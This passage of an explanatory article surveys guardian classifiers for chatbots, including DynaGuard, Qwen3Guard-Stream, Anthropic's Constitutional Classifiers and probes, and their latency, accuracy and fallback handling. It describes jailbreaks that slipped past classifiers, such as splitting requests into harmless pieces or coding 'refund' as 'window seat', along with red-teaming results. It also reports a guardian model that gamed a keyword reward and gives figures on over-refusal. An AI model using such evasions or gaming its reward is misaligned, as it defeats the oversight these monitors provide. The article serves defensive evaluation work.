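Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and six of the eight are correct. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and each wrong attempt has a larger effect than each correct one. If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example, so this stage concentrates on cases that the model sometimes gets wrong.

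The full objective also limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an attempt, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Hoover and colleagues stopped at 11,000 examples because performance levelled off. Further training improved results on their own data but worsened them on the safety data.

### What the DynaBench results show

The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations that are harder than most of the training data. People sketched each scenario, and language models helped write the dialogue. The typical policy has ten rules, none of them from the training set.

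One scenario is set in a gym whose chatbot must not reveal members' appointment times. A user asks about Stefani Germanotta's sessions, and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks to book their own session before noon if Germanotta has one on 15 August, and after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers 9 and 10 a.m. This discloses that she has a session that day, although neither the user nor the chatbot says so. To catch this, a guardian model has to connect the condition in the question with the times in the answer.

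DynaGuard-8B reached an F1 of 73.1% on this test with reasoning and 72.5% without. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 60.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1%. Across DynaBench and six safety tests, DynaGuard-8B averaged 79.7% with reasoning and 78.4% in its faster mode without reasoning.

Hoover and colleagues built both the model and the test, which favours DynaGuard even though the training and test sets share no rules. In their side experiments, Qwen3-4B scored 26.7% on DynaBench before any extra training. Training on safety data alone raised this to 33.3%, but training on 40,000 labelled examples from the DynaBench training set raised it to 75.9%, without any reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the same type of material as the test.

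Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard on rules that other people wrote. They used the instructions in IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, as policies and had DynaGuard judge the answers of another model, Ministral-8B. Ministral-8B had broken its instructions in 232 of 541 answers. DynaGuard caught 157 of these and wrongly flagged 43 of the others, for a recall of 68%, a precision of 79% and an F1 of 73%. That is about as good as its performance on DynaBench, which is reassuring. But many IFEval instructions concern format, such as using bulleted lists, which is a different kind of problem from enforcing a refund policy.

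DynaGuard-8B got 1.4% of the cases with industry-specific policies wrong, but 60.7% of those built around rules with several clauses and 73.4% of those that depend on factual knowledge. The airline's refund rule has several clauses, so the model may be unreliable on it. The airline could use the labelling method and check each clause separately, but it would have to run the guardian model several times per answer.

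IBM's figures for Granite Guardian also suggest that custom rules need their own training. On a test based on IFEval, version 4.1 has a balanced accuracy of 0.844, against 0.458 for version 3.3. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on texts that meet a criterion and texts that don't, so random guessing would get about 0.5, slightly better than version 3.3. IBM doesn't explain the low score, but part of the reason may be that its sample code for version 3.3 treats "yes" as the risky verdict, while in this test "yes" means that the answer did what the user asked.

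### Testing whether the rules matter

A guardian model could do fairly well on custom policies by spotting answers that look like violations, without making much use of the rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested DynaGuard-8B for this. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and ran the model again. The correct verdict was now "safe", but DynaGuard switched to it in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, switched in 64%, and its reasoning version in 82%.

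They also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference to the verdict. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.65% to 74.23%.

These results weaken the main argument for supplying the policy at the time of use. If the airline deleted its rule against partial refunds, a guardian model that behaves this way might keep flagging them.

Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training weakened its ability to follow the rules it is given. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because they compared DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B and not with the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. They also describe DynaGuard as a guardian model that doesn't reason, so they presumably ran it in its fast mode, and they were presenting a competitor to it. Still, 36% is a poor result for a model whose purpose is to apply the supplied policy. The airline can repeat the experiment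 in an afternoon by deleting a rule and checking which verdicts change.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guardian models, such as Liu and colleagues' GuardReasoner, write out their reasoning before judging. For each exchange, GuardReasoner writes a few steps of analysis and then three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

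GuardReasoner's training data came from four datasets that had labels but no reasoning. GPT-4o received each prompt and answer with the correct labels and wrote the steps in between, producing 460,000 steps for about 127,000 examples. GuardReasoner then learned to imitate this reasoning, which GPT-4o had written to justify verdicts it already had. In a second stage, GuardReasoner tried the same examples several times. When it got an example right on some attempts and wrong on others, further training taught it to prefer the correct attempts, with more weight on the examples it failed more often.

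Liu and colleagues argue that a guardian model that reasons isn't limited to fixed categories, because it can work out why something is harmful even if no category fits. Results on DynaBench don't support this for company rules. When Hoover and colleagues put their policies into GuardReasoner-8B's prompt, its F1 was 51.1% if it answered directly and 22.0% if it reasoned. GuardReasoner was trained on general harms, so its reasoning may have focused on those instead of the policy.

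With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, developers can choose how much the model reasons about their policy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues timed it against faster models on the same hardware:

| Guardian model | Tokens written | Average time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 0.8 s |
| DynaGuard-8B, fast mode | 58 | 2.3 s |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 151 | 6.7 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 199 | 8.1 s |
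| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 570 | 22.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 1,600 | 63.0 s |

A customer waiting for an answer about baggage won't put up with a minute's delay. gpt-oss-safeguard's average F1 also fell as it spent more time reasoning, from 90.5% at low effort to 90.0% at medium and 82.0% at high.

Granite Guardian 4.1 shows a similar pattern, with smaller differences. In IBM Research's tests, it did slightly better without reasoning on safety (an F1 of 0.79 against 0.78), custom criteria and tool calls. Reasoning gave it a tiny advantage in checking answers against retrieved documents (a balanced accuracy of 0.764 against 0.760). That task seems the most likely to benefit from reasoning, because the model has to find the relevant passage before it can compare the answer with it.

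The better argument for reasoning is that it produces an explanation. In IBM's example about the Andy Warhol film, the guardian model quotes the sentence with the correct date, states the contradiction and identifies the wrong date in the answer. That explanation could help an airline employee review a flagged promise, or help a primary model revise its answer. The reasoning is less useful in another IBM example, where a user's message includes a Social Security number and the model writes six paragraphs before concluding that this is personal information.

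An explanation can also be misleading. IBM Research cautions that the reasoning "may not be faithful", meaning it may not reflect what produced the verdict. If Granite Guardian flags the bereavement answer and cites the rule on requests before travel, staff can check that the rule applies, but they can't conclude that the model would have passed the answer without that rule. Deleting the rule and running the check again would give better evidence.

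Two newer designs aim to keep the benefits of reasoning with less computation. Kazemi Rad and colleagues' model, AdaGuard, estimates how difficult each rule is to judge for a given input and writes out its reasoning only for the difficult ones. During training, it received the highest reward when reasoning corrected a verdict that would otherwise have been wrong, and the heaviest penalty when reasoning made a correct one wrong. The team reports an average F1 of 89.3% with no reasoning, 89.7% with reasoning on every rule and 90.3% with selective reasoning. The average times were 2.6, 11.6 and 7.5 seconds, respectively. Selective reasoning therefore scored one point higher than no reasoning but took nearly three times as long.

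Li and colleagues' LPG does most of its reasoning without writing words. It works through ten internal steps, trained to carry the gist of a written analysis, and then writes only the verdict and the number of the violated rule. Li and colleagues report that it runs about 11 times as fast as a Qwen3 model of the same size that writes out its full reasoning. The airline would get "unsafe, policy 3" without an explanation, but a reviewer could use the number to look up the rule.

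## How does it run alongside the primary model in real time?

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text while the primary model is still writing it. A guardian model has to keep up or make the customer wait. The developer can run the guardian model on the prompt, either before the primary model starts or while it is working, or on the answer, either as it streams or once it is finished. A later check has more text to go on, but by then the customer has either waited longer or read more of the answer.

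### A timeline with invented latencies

A customer asks the airline's chatbot about a bereavement fare. Suppose the primary model takes 0.5 seconds to start and then writes 50 tokens per second, so it finishes its 200-token answer after 4.5 seconds. Tokens 101 to 120 contain a false promise that she can claim the discount after her trip. Each guardian model check takes 0.3 seconds. These latencies are invented, and real ones depend on the models, the hardware and the length of the text.

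| When the guardian model runs | First words on screen | Verdict on the promise | What she could have read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt, before the primary model starts | 0.8 s | None | The whole answer |
| On the prompt, in parallel with the primary model | 0.5 s | None | The whole answer |
| On each 50-token chunk, before it appears | 1.8 s | 3.8 s | Tokens 1 to 100 |
| On each 50-token chunk, after it appears | 0.5 s | 3.8 s | Tokens 1 to 165, with the promise |
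| On the finished answer | 4.8 s | 4.8 s | Nothing |

A guardian model that reads only the prompt can't catch this promise, because the customer's question is harmless. Holding back each chunk until the guardian model has checked it delays the start of the answer by 1.3 seconds but keeps the promise off the screen. If the chatbot shows each chunk first, the complete promise is visible for 0.9 seconds before the verdict arrives. The software can then delete it, but the customer may already have read or copied it. In the Air Canada case, a screenshot of the chatbot's answer was part of the evidence.

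If the guardian checks only the finished answer, the delay is tolerable for a 200-token answer. For a 1,000-token answer, the user would wait 20.8 seconds for the first words, but checking chunk by chunk would still show them after 1.8 seconds.

### Checking the prompt

Checking the prompt stops a bad request with the least computation, because the primary model never has to answer it. Wang and colleagues measured how much longer a system took to respond with a guardrail than without one. On ordinary requests, most guardrails added no more than about half a second. Every guardian model they ran on both prompts and answers added more delay on answers, because it had to wait for the primary model to finish. On attack prompts, some prompt checks made the system faster, because refusing early saved the time needed to write an answer. GuardReasoner was slow on both prompts and answers because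 it writes out its reasoning.

The guardian's position made much less difference to security in their tests. Without a guardrail, an average of 23.7% of attacks on Meta's Llama 3 succeeded. With a guardian model called WildGuard, 14.3% succeeded when it read prompts and 15.8% when it read answers. But these attackers were all asking for something harmful, so their prompts contained some trace of what they wanted. The airline mostly needs to catch wrong answers to innocent questions, so these results don't suggest that it can skip checking answers.

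Running the prompt check in parallel with the primary model removes most of the delay. OpenAI's software for building agents does this by default, but OpenAI warns in the documentation that the primary model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardian model flags the prompt. A tool call might be much more serious than a few wasted tokens. If the airline's chatbot can issue refunds, for example, it may send the money before the check finishes. OpenAI therefore advises developers to finish the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and to run the two in parallel when speed matters more.

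### Checking the answer as it streams

For streamed answers, the developer chooses the size of each chunk and whether the customer sees it before or after the check. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, NeMo Guardrails uses 200-token chunks by default and carries 50 tokens over from one chunk to the next for continuity. By default, it also sends text to the user before the output rail checks it. An airline that turned on streaming and changed no other settings would therefore be in the fourth row of the table, and its guardian model would often flag promises that customers had already read.

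There is also commercial pressure in this direction. Microsoft announced an asynchronous content filter for its Azure service that returns text immediately, without buffering it first. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, addresses complaints that answers on Azure arrive slowly and in big chunks. Users report that switching to the asynchronous filter fixes this. The switch makes the chatbot feel faster, but text can reach the customer before the filter has finished checking it.

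Unfinished text is also harder to judge. "We will refund your ticket in full" breaks the airline's policy for most customers, but the next words might be "if we cancel your flight". Many guardian models were trained only on complete answers, and Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference* that this makes them less accurate on partial ones. The researchers built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers with finer-grained labels so that a model could learn directly from partial text.

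*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes two other approaches to this problem. SentGuard holds text back until it has about a sentence, and StreamGuard forecasts how harmful the likely continuations are. A forecast could stop the false promise before the chatbot finishes writing it, but it could also stop the sentence about cancelled flights, which would have turned out to be correct.

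Frequent checks create a further problem with false positives. In the tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026), an answer counts as unsafe if the guardian model triggers at any point, which is also roughly how a live system has to work. Suppose a guardian model checks every token and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability q. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer of n tokens would be

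1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a guardian wrongly flags q = 0.1% of harmless tokens, and its errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a good answer of n = 300 tokens. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but a tiny per-token error rate could still lead the guardian to interrupt many good answers.

### Qwen3Guard's token-by-token verdicts

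The streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard checks every token (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). The system sends the prompt to the primary model and the guardian model at the same time. The guardian model labels the prompt safe, controversial or unsafe, and the surrounding software decides whether to interrupt the conversation. If the conversation continues, each token of the answer goes to the guardian model as soon as the primary model has written it.

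Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, known as heads, attached to its final layer, so it outputs labels instead of writing a verdict in words. One head labels the prompt, and the other labels the answer after each new token. The model processes the text itself, so it doesn't need access to the primary model's activations. To reduce false alarms, it flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial.

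Training the answer head required a label for every token, but people find it hard to agree on the exact token where an answer becomes harmful, so Zhao and colleagues automated the labeling. They cut each bad answer off after each token and had several language models continue it many times. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the point where the harm begins. This test can flag a harmless token, because some models drift into harmful text however the text begins. So another language model also judged the text up to that point, instructed not to guess what came next. The first token that failed both tests marked the boundary, and every token from there on got the label of the whole answer.

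The main benefit of Qwen3Guard-Stream is speed. It processes each token once, so its running time grows almost in line with the length of the text. An ordinary guardian model can also check an answer as it streams, but it has to reread the answer from the start at each check. If it runs after every 32 tokens, a 320-token answer takes ten runs, over 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 320 tokens, or 1,760 tokens in total. For a 3,200-token answer, the total is 161,600, about 50 times the length of the answer.

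Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of around two points compared with the version that reads finished text. For answers in English, the average F1 of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 83.7% to 81.8%. Some losses were much bigger. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 64.4% on a multilingual set of prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the flag came at the right moment. Annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers, and in nearly 86% of cases the guardian model's first flag fell within that sentence. A flag in the right sentence may still come after the words that matter. The test also left out answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the remaining cases were probably clearer than usual. The guardian model did worse on 569 examples that included the primary model's written reasoning, which is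 long and unstructured. It detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

A small buffer can keep users from seeing any of the flagged text. In one experiment, the system held back 40 tokens. After a flag, it deleted the bad passage and had the primary model try again, up to five times. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the primary model also wrote out its reasoning. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, that would be 1.4 seconds or about 2 seconds.

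### Why Anthropic reads the prompt and answer together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

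The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the answer as it streamed. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing turned up two kinds of attack that still worked. In one, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and has the primary model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets the primary model to disguise its answer. For example, a customer could tell the airline's chatbot to write "window seat" whenever it means "refund". The reply "I've approved your window seat" looks fine unless you also read the prompt. Both kinds of attack can also make the primary model's answers worse. With some jailbreaks, its score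 on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to as low as 32%. But the size of the drop varied between methods, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it as a defence.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. Llama Guard could already read both in 2023, but Anthropic's version does so continuously as the answer streams, so it can stop an answer halfway.

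To test the exchange classifier, Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for a single method of attack that would get Claude to answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers that scored at least half as well as those of a model without safeguards. Red-teamers found 2 such vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate for a rebuilt version of the old system, where they found 13 in 695,000. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

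### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most people who talk to Claude aren't trying to build a weapon, so running a compute-heavy classifier on every exchange is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its flag leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

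If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the costly one c₂, and the cheap one escalates a share p of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose the first classifier uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalates 10% of exchanges to it. With c₂ set to 1, the cascade uses 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. The first classifier accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or about 77%, of that total, as the paper reports.

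Cutting the escalated share from 10% to 5% would therefore lower the total by only about 12%. To reduce it much further, the team had to find a more efficient way to screen all the traffic.

### A probe that costs almost nothing

Cunningham and colleagues used a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the primary model's existing activations after each token. They estimated that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Because a probe needs the primary model's activations, an airline that rents its chatbot's model from another company would normally have to rely on that company to run one.

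A probe that scores every token has the same problem with false alarms as any other streaming check. Anthropic's probe deals with it by smoothing, which means that each new score only partly replaces a running average:

new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

Take α = 0.5 and a starting average of 0. One stray score of 8 followed by zeros gives averages of 4, 2 and 1, while three 8s in a row give 4, 6 and 7. With a threshold of 5, the stray score has no effect and the run of high scores triggers a flag. (These numbers are invented.)

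Training the probe was awkward because each label applied to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may start with 200 perfectly innocent tokens, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those tokens as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position t in the text a weight that depends on its smoothed score z:

weight of t = exp(zₜ) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

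If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99% of the weight, so the probe can give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty. This is appropriate because a single flag would cut off the rest of the answer.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used to compare them, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights worked almost as well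 for the probe and the small classifier.

The final system uses the probe twice. It first screens every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the system runs the Haiku-based classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are logits. A large negative score means the content is almost certainly harmless, a large positive score means it is almost certainly harmful, and 0 means even odds. For example, a probe score of 1.2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.69, or about a 33% probability of harm. So a mildly positive probe score needn't lead to a refusal if the classifier's score is clearly negative.

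### How well the final system did

Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the system usually records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have ended in a refusal.

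Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. They found no method that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation, relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
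| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (rebuilt) | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The probe explains only part of this saving. Using a probe that needs almost no computation and escalating 5.5% of traffic would reduce computation by a factor of about 18, so the rest presumably came from classifiers that need less computation and from more efficient software.

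How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. But a rebuilt version of the original refused only 0.073% of production queries, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The final system did worse than the exchange classifier, refusing 500 queries per million against 380, though that seems reasonable for a 40-fold saving in compute.

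The security figures are based on very few discoveries. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found one in the final system and two in the exchange classifier, a difference too small to be meaningful. Anthropic also changed the test partway through, replacing four of the eight questions and giving red-teamers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably made the later attacks stronger, which counts in the final system's favour.

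The evidence is fairly good that the final system is at least as hard to break as the old one while using a small fraction of the compute. The evidence that it is several times harder to break is weaker. The developer ran all of these tests on its own models, with its own definition of success. The tests cover only a narrow group of weapons-related topics, so they don't measure how well the same design would enforce, for example, a refund policy.

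Anthropic's team also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked. The airline could have the same problem if, for example, its website displayed a chunk before the verdict came back.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has found similar savings in its work on prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a full language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe never causes a refusal without a second check.

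Google's cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe's cost is negligible, the cascade formula implies that only about 2% of prompts went to Flash. In another comparison, the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Many probes average their scores over the whole text, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the result. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that keep only the highest score. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest window, so a single odd token has less influence. Training on long prompts instead would have required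 over ten times the resources for similar results.

Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack prompts. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts and left probes on the model's answers for future work. They report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the prompt in response to the defence.

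## What happens when the guardian model flags something?

A guardian model's verdict doesn't stop anything by itself. The developer writes software that reads the verdict and acts on it, so the same flag can lead to a refusal in one product and a corrected answer in another. Suppose the airline's guardian model flags the chatbot's answer to the grieving customer, "Fly tonight, and we should be able to look at the fare when you're back." The airline could respond in any of these ways:

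| Response | What the software does | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (hard gating) | Replaces the answer with a stock text | "I can't help with that." |
| Fallback | Sends her question to another model | A new answer, perhaps with the same mistake |
| Warning (soft gating) | Adds the guardian model's advice to the prompt and runs the primary model again | A new answer, which may or may not follow the advice |
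| Rewriting | Has a model correct the answer | "Please request the bereavement fare before you fly." |
| Human review | Holds the answer for an employee | Nothing until someone reads it |

### Refusing

A refusal is the simplest response, and it reliably keeps flagged text from the customer if the software checks the text before displaying it. It is also the most annoying response when the flag is wrong. In the earlier table of ten answers, two customers who were owed a refund would have learned only that the chatbot couldn't help them.

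The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people requests to a chatbot, each with an innocent or a malicious reason for asking, and showed them one of five kinds of answer. The participants rated 3,840 exchanges. Answers that gave general information without usable details, and without openly refusing, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat "I can't answer that." The assigned reason made almost no difference to the reactions. People preferred a full answer even when playing someone with bad intentions, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right.

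For the airline, a vague answer could be worse than a flat refusal. A customer who is told only that "Many airlines offer reduced fares to bereaved families", which is true, might board without requesting the fare. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a more useful approach, used in a chatbot that answers questions about university policies. When the chatbot rejects a question as out of scope, it searches for related material that it is allowed to discuss and suggests a reworded question. This adds about 150 milliseconds. The airline's chatbot could suggest "How do I request a bereavement fare before I travel?"

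### Sending the request to another model

Anthropic uses fallback for several of its current models and documents the process in detail. Suppose a security engineer at the airline has fixed a flaw in the booking site. To test the fix, she asks software her team built on Claude Fable 5 for an attack that exploits the flaw. Her purpose is legitimate, but Anthropic's classifier flags the request.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, her team's software then receives a normal response with the status code 200, which means the request succeeded. The "stop_reason" field contains "refusal", and another field gives the policy category, here "cyber", and a short explanation, though both can be empty. The other categories cover biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy. Because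 the status code signals success, a monitoring tool that only counts errors will miss these refusals.

If the team hasn't set up a fallback, the request ends there. If it has, Anthropic's system retries the request on another model. The team can name up to three models to try in order, or let Anthropic choose one based on the category flagged. Some categories have no recommended fallback. For example, a request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning stays refused under the default setting. The fallback runs only after a classifier's refusal, not when a server is overloaded.

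What happens next depends on when the flag comes:

- **Before any output.** The answer comes entirely from the fallback model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. A marker at the start records which model declined, which one took over and the category.
- **Midway through a streamed answer.** The text already on the engineer's screen stays there, and the fallback model continues from it. A marker shows where one model's text ends and the other's begins.
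- **Midway through an answer that isn't streamed.** The system leaves out the unfinished text, and the fallback model starts afresh without seeing it.

For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation that allow fallback go straight to the fallback model. Anthropic does this to avoid an attempt that would predictably fail, since the flagged request is still part of the conversation. To recognise the conversation, the system stores a hash, a code computed from the text, instead of the text itself. A false positive can therefore affect later answers too. If the engineer next asks for help with the layout of the booking page, the less capable model will probably answer. These later answers carry no marker because no model has declined the new request, so her team has to check the usage record to see which model replied.

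The billing rules are indirect evidence of the classifiers' accuracy. Under the launch rules in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), developers did not pay for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. Anthropic now charges for such refusals in three categories: biology, competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning. It says it measures few false positives in these categories and that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Refusals in the cyber category are still free, which suggests that false positives like the engineer's are more common there.

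People who use Anthropic's own apps get more explanation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a notice tells them that the model has switched, and a label names the one that answered. The app then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back, though changing back may trigger the same flag again. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to the other model. The classifiers also read files, search results and the app's memory of earlier chats, so something the user never typed can cause a switch. Constellation Research reported that the downgrades drew some complaints when Fable 5 launched, even with the notice. Customers of a company that builds on Claude may not learn of a switch, because Anthropic sends this information to the developer.

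OpenAI has used fallback in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company considered better at following safety guidelines. The system was in use by October 2025, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) added that some of these conversations would go to the faster GPT-5 Instant. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users received no other notice.

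Whether to fall back to a weaker or a stronger model should depend on the cause of the problem. A weaker model is safer when the danger comes from capability, as when a model helps someone write an attack. The airline's danger is that the model gets the airline's own rules wrong, which a weaker model is more likely to do. If the airline uses fallback for flagged refund answers, it should choose a stronger model or one with better access to the fare policy.

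### Warning the primary model

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* proposes soft gating because a guardian model can be stricter than the rules the primary model is meant to follow. Under hard gating, the guardian model's decision is always final, even when the primary model could have given an acceptable answer.

Let x be the user's prompt and f the primary model. The guardian model reads x and returns a label c and an explanation e. Hard gating works like this:

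answer = f(x) if c is "safe"; otherwise answer = refusal(c)

Some systems also show the explanation, which changes the second part to refusal(c, e), but the user still gets no help. Soft gating joins the guardian model's output to the prompt:

answer = f([risk: c, explanation: e] + x)

The primary model always writes the answer. The formula puts the advice before the prompt, though the template in the paper's appendix puts it after.

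The paper's guardian model, GuardAdvisor, labels prompts as harmful or harmless. It can also attach advice to a harmless prompt if the prompt contains typos or other noise, or if the primary model might answer as if it had information it lacks, such as the live weather forecast in Paris. Other harmless prompts go to the primary model unchanged.

This suits the airline fairly well. A similar model, given the fare policy, could read the grieving customer's question and warn the chatbot that customers must request the bereavement fare before travel. DynaGuard's written explanations could also serve as advice.

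The team built GuardAdvisor from Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Its dataset combines more than 208,000 prompts from over 55 public sources with explanations written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on this data made GuardAdvisor overcautious. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method DynaGuard also uses, then corrected much of this. At first the reward depended on matching keywords, and GuardAdvisor learned to exploit this. In one case it labelled a request harmless and then explained at length why the request was harmful. The team replaced the keyword check with a language model that gives a reward only if the label is correct and the explanation agrees with it.

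#### How much delay it adds

GuardAdvisor took less than 5% of the time that the two primary models needed in tests on high-end data-centre chips. Each primary model had 7 or 8 billion parameters. GuardAdvisor increased the total delay by 2.3% when 0.1% of prompts were harmful, and by 10.1% when 10% were.

The averages for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, fit a simple sum. Working backwards from the published figures, the guardian model adds about 22 milliseconds to every prompt, and each harmful prompt requires a second run of the primary model, which takes about 443 milliseconds:

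added delay ≈ 22 ms + share of harmful prompts × 443 ms

If 10% of prompts are harmful, this adds 66 milliseconds to an average of 802, or about 8%. The calculation leaves out harmless prompts that also trigger advice, such as those with typos, and an airline would get many of these. The airline could avoid the second run by waiting for the guardian model before starting the primary one.

#### Whether the answers improve

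To test answer quality, the team had GPT-4o-mini answer harmless prompts with and without advice, and a language model chose the better answer. The "noisy prompts" had typos or similar flaws, and the "honesty prompts" asked for things the model might not know or be able to do. The remaining few per cent of comparisons were ties.

| Source of the advice | Noisy prompts: better with advice / without | Honesty prompts: better with advice / without |
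|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.1% / 34.3% | 68.8% / 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% / 52.2% | 64.0% / 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% / 59.1% | 54.5% / 44.1% |

GuardAdvisor's advice helped in both groups, but GPT-4o's advice on noisy prompts made the answer worse more often than better. The honesty result also needs some caution, because the advice prompts the model to admit its limitations, and the judge was told to rank that above solving the user's problem.

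The evidence on over-refusal is much weaker. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* states that the method substantially reduces unnecessary refusals, but it gives two examples and no refusal rate, which shows that soft gating can avoid a needless refusal but not how often it does. In one example, the advice steers a creative writing request towards a romantic but non-explicit text. In the other, the advice identifies a question about reproductive health as educational, and the primary model answers it.

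### Can the primary model ignore the warning?

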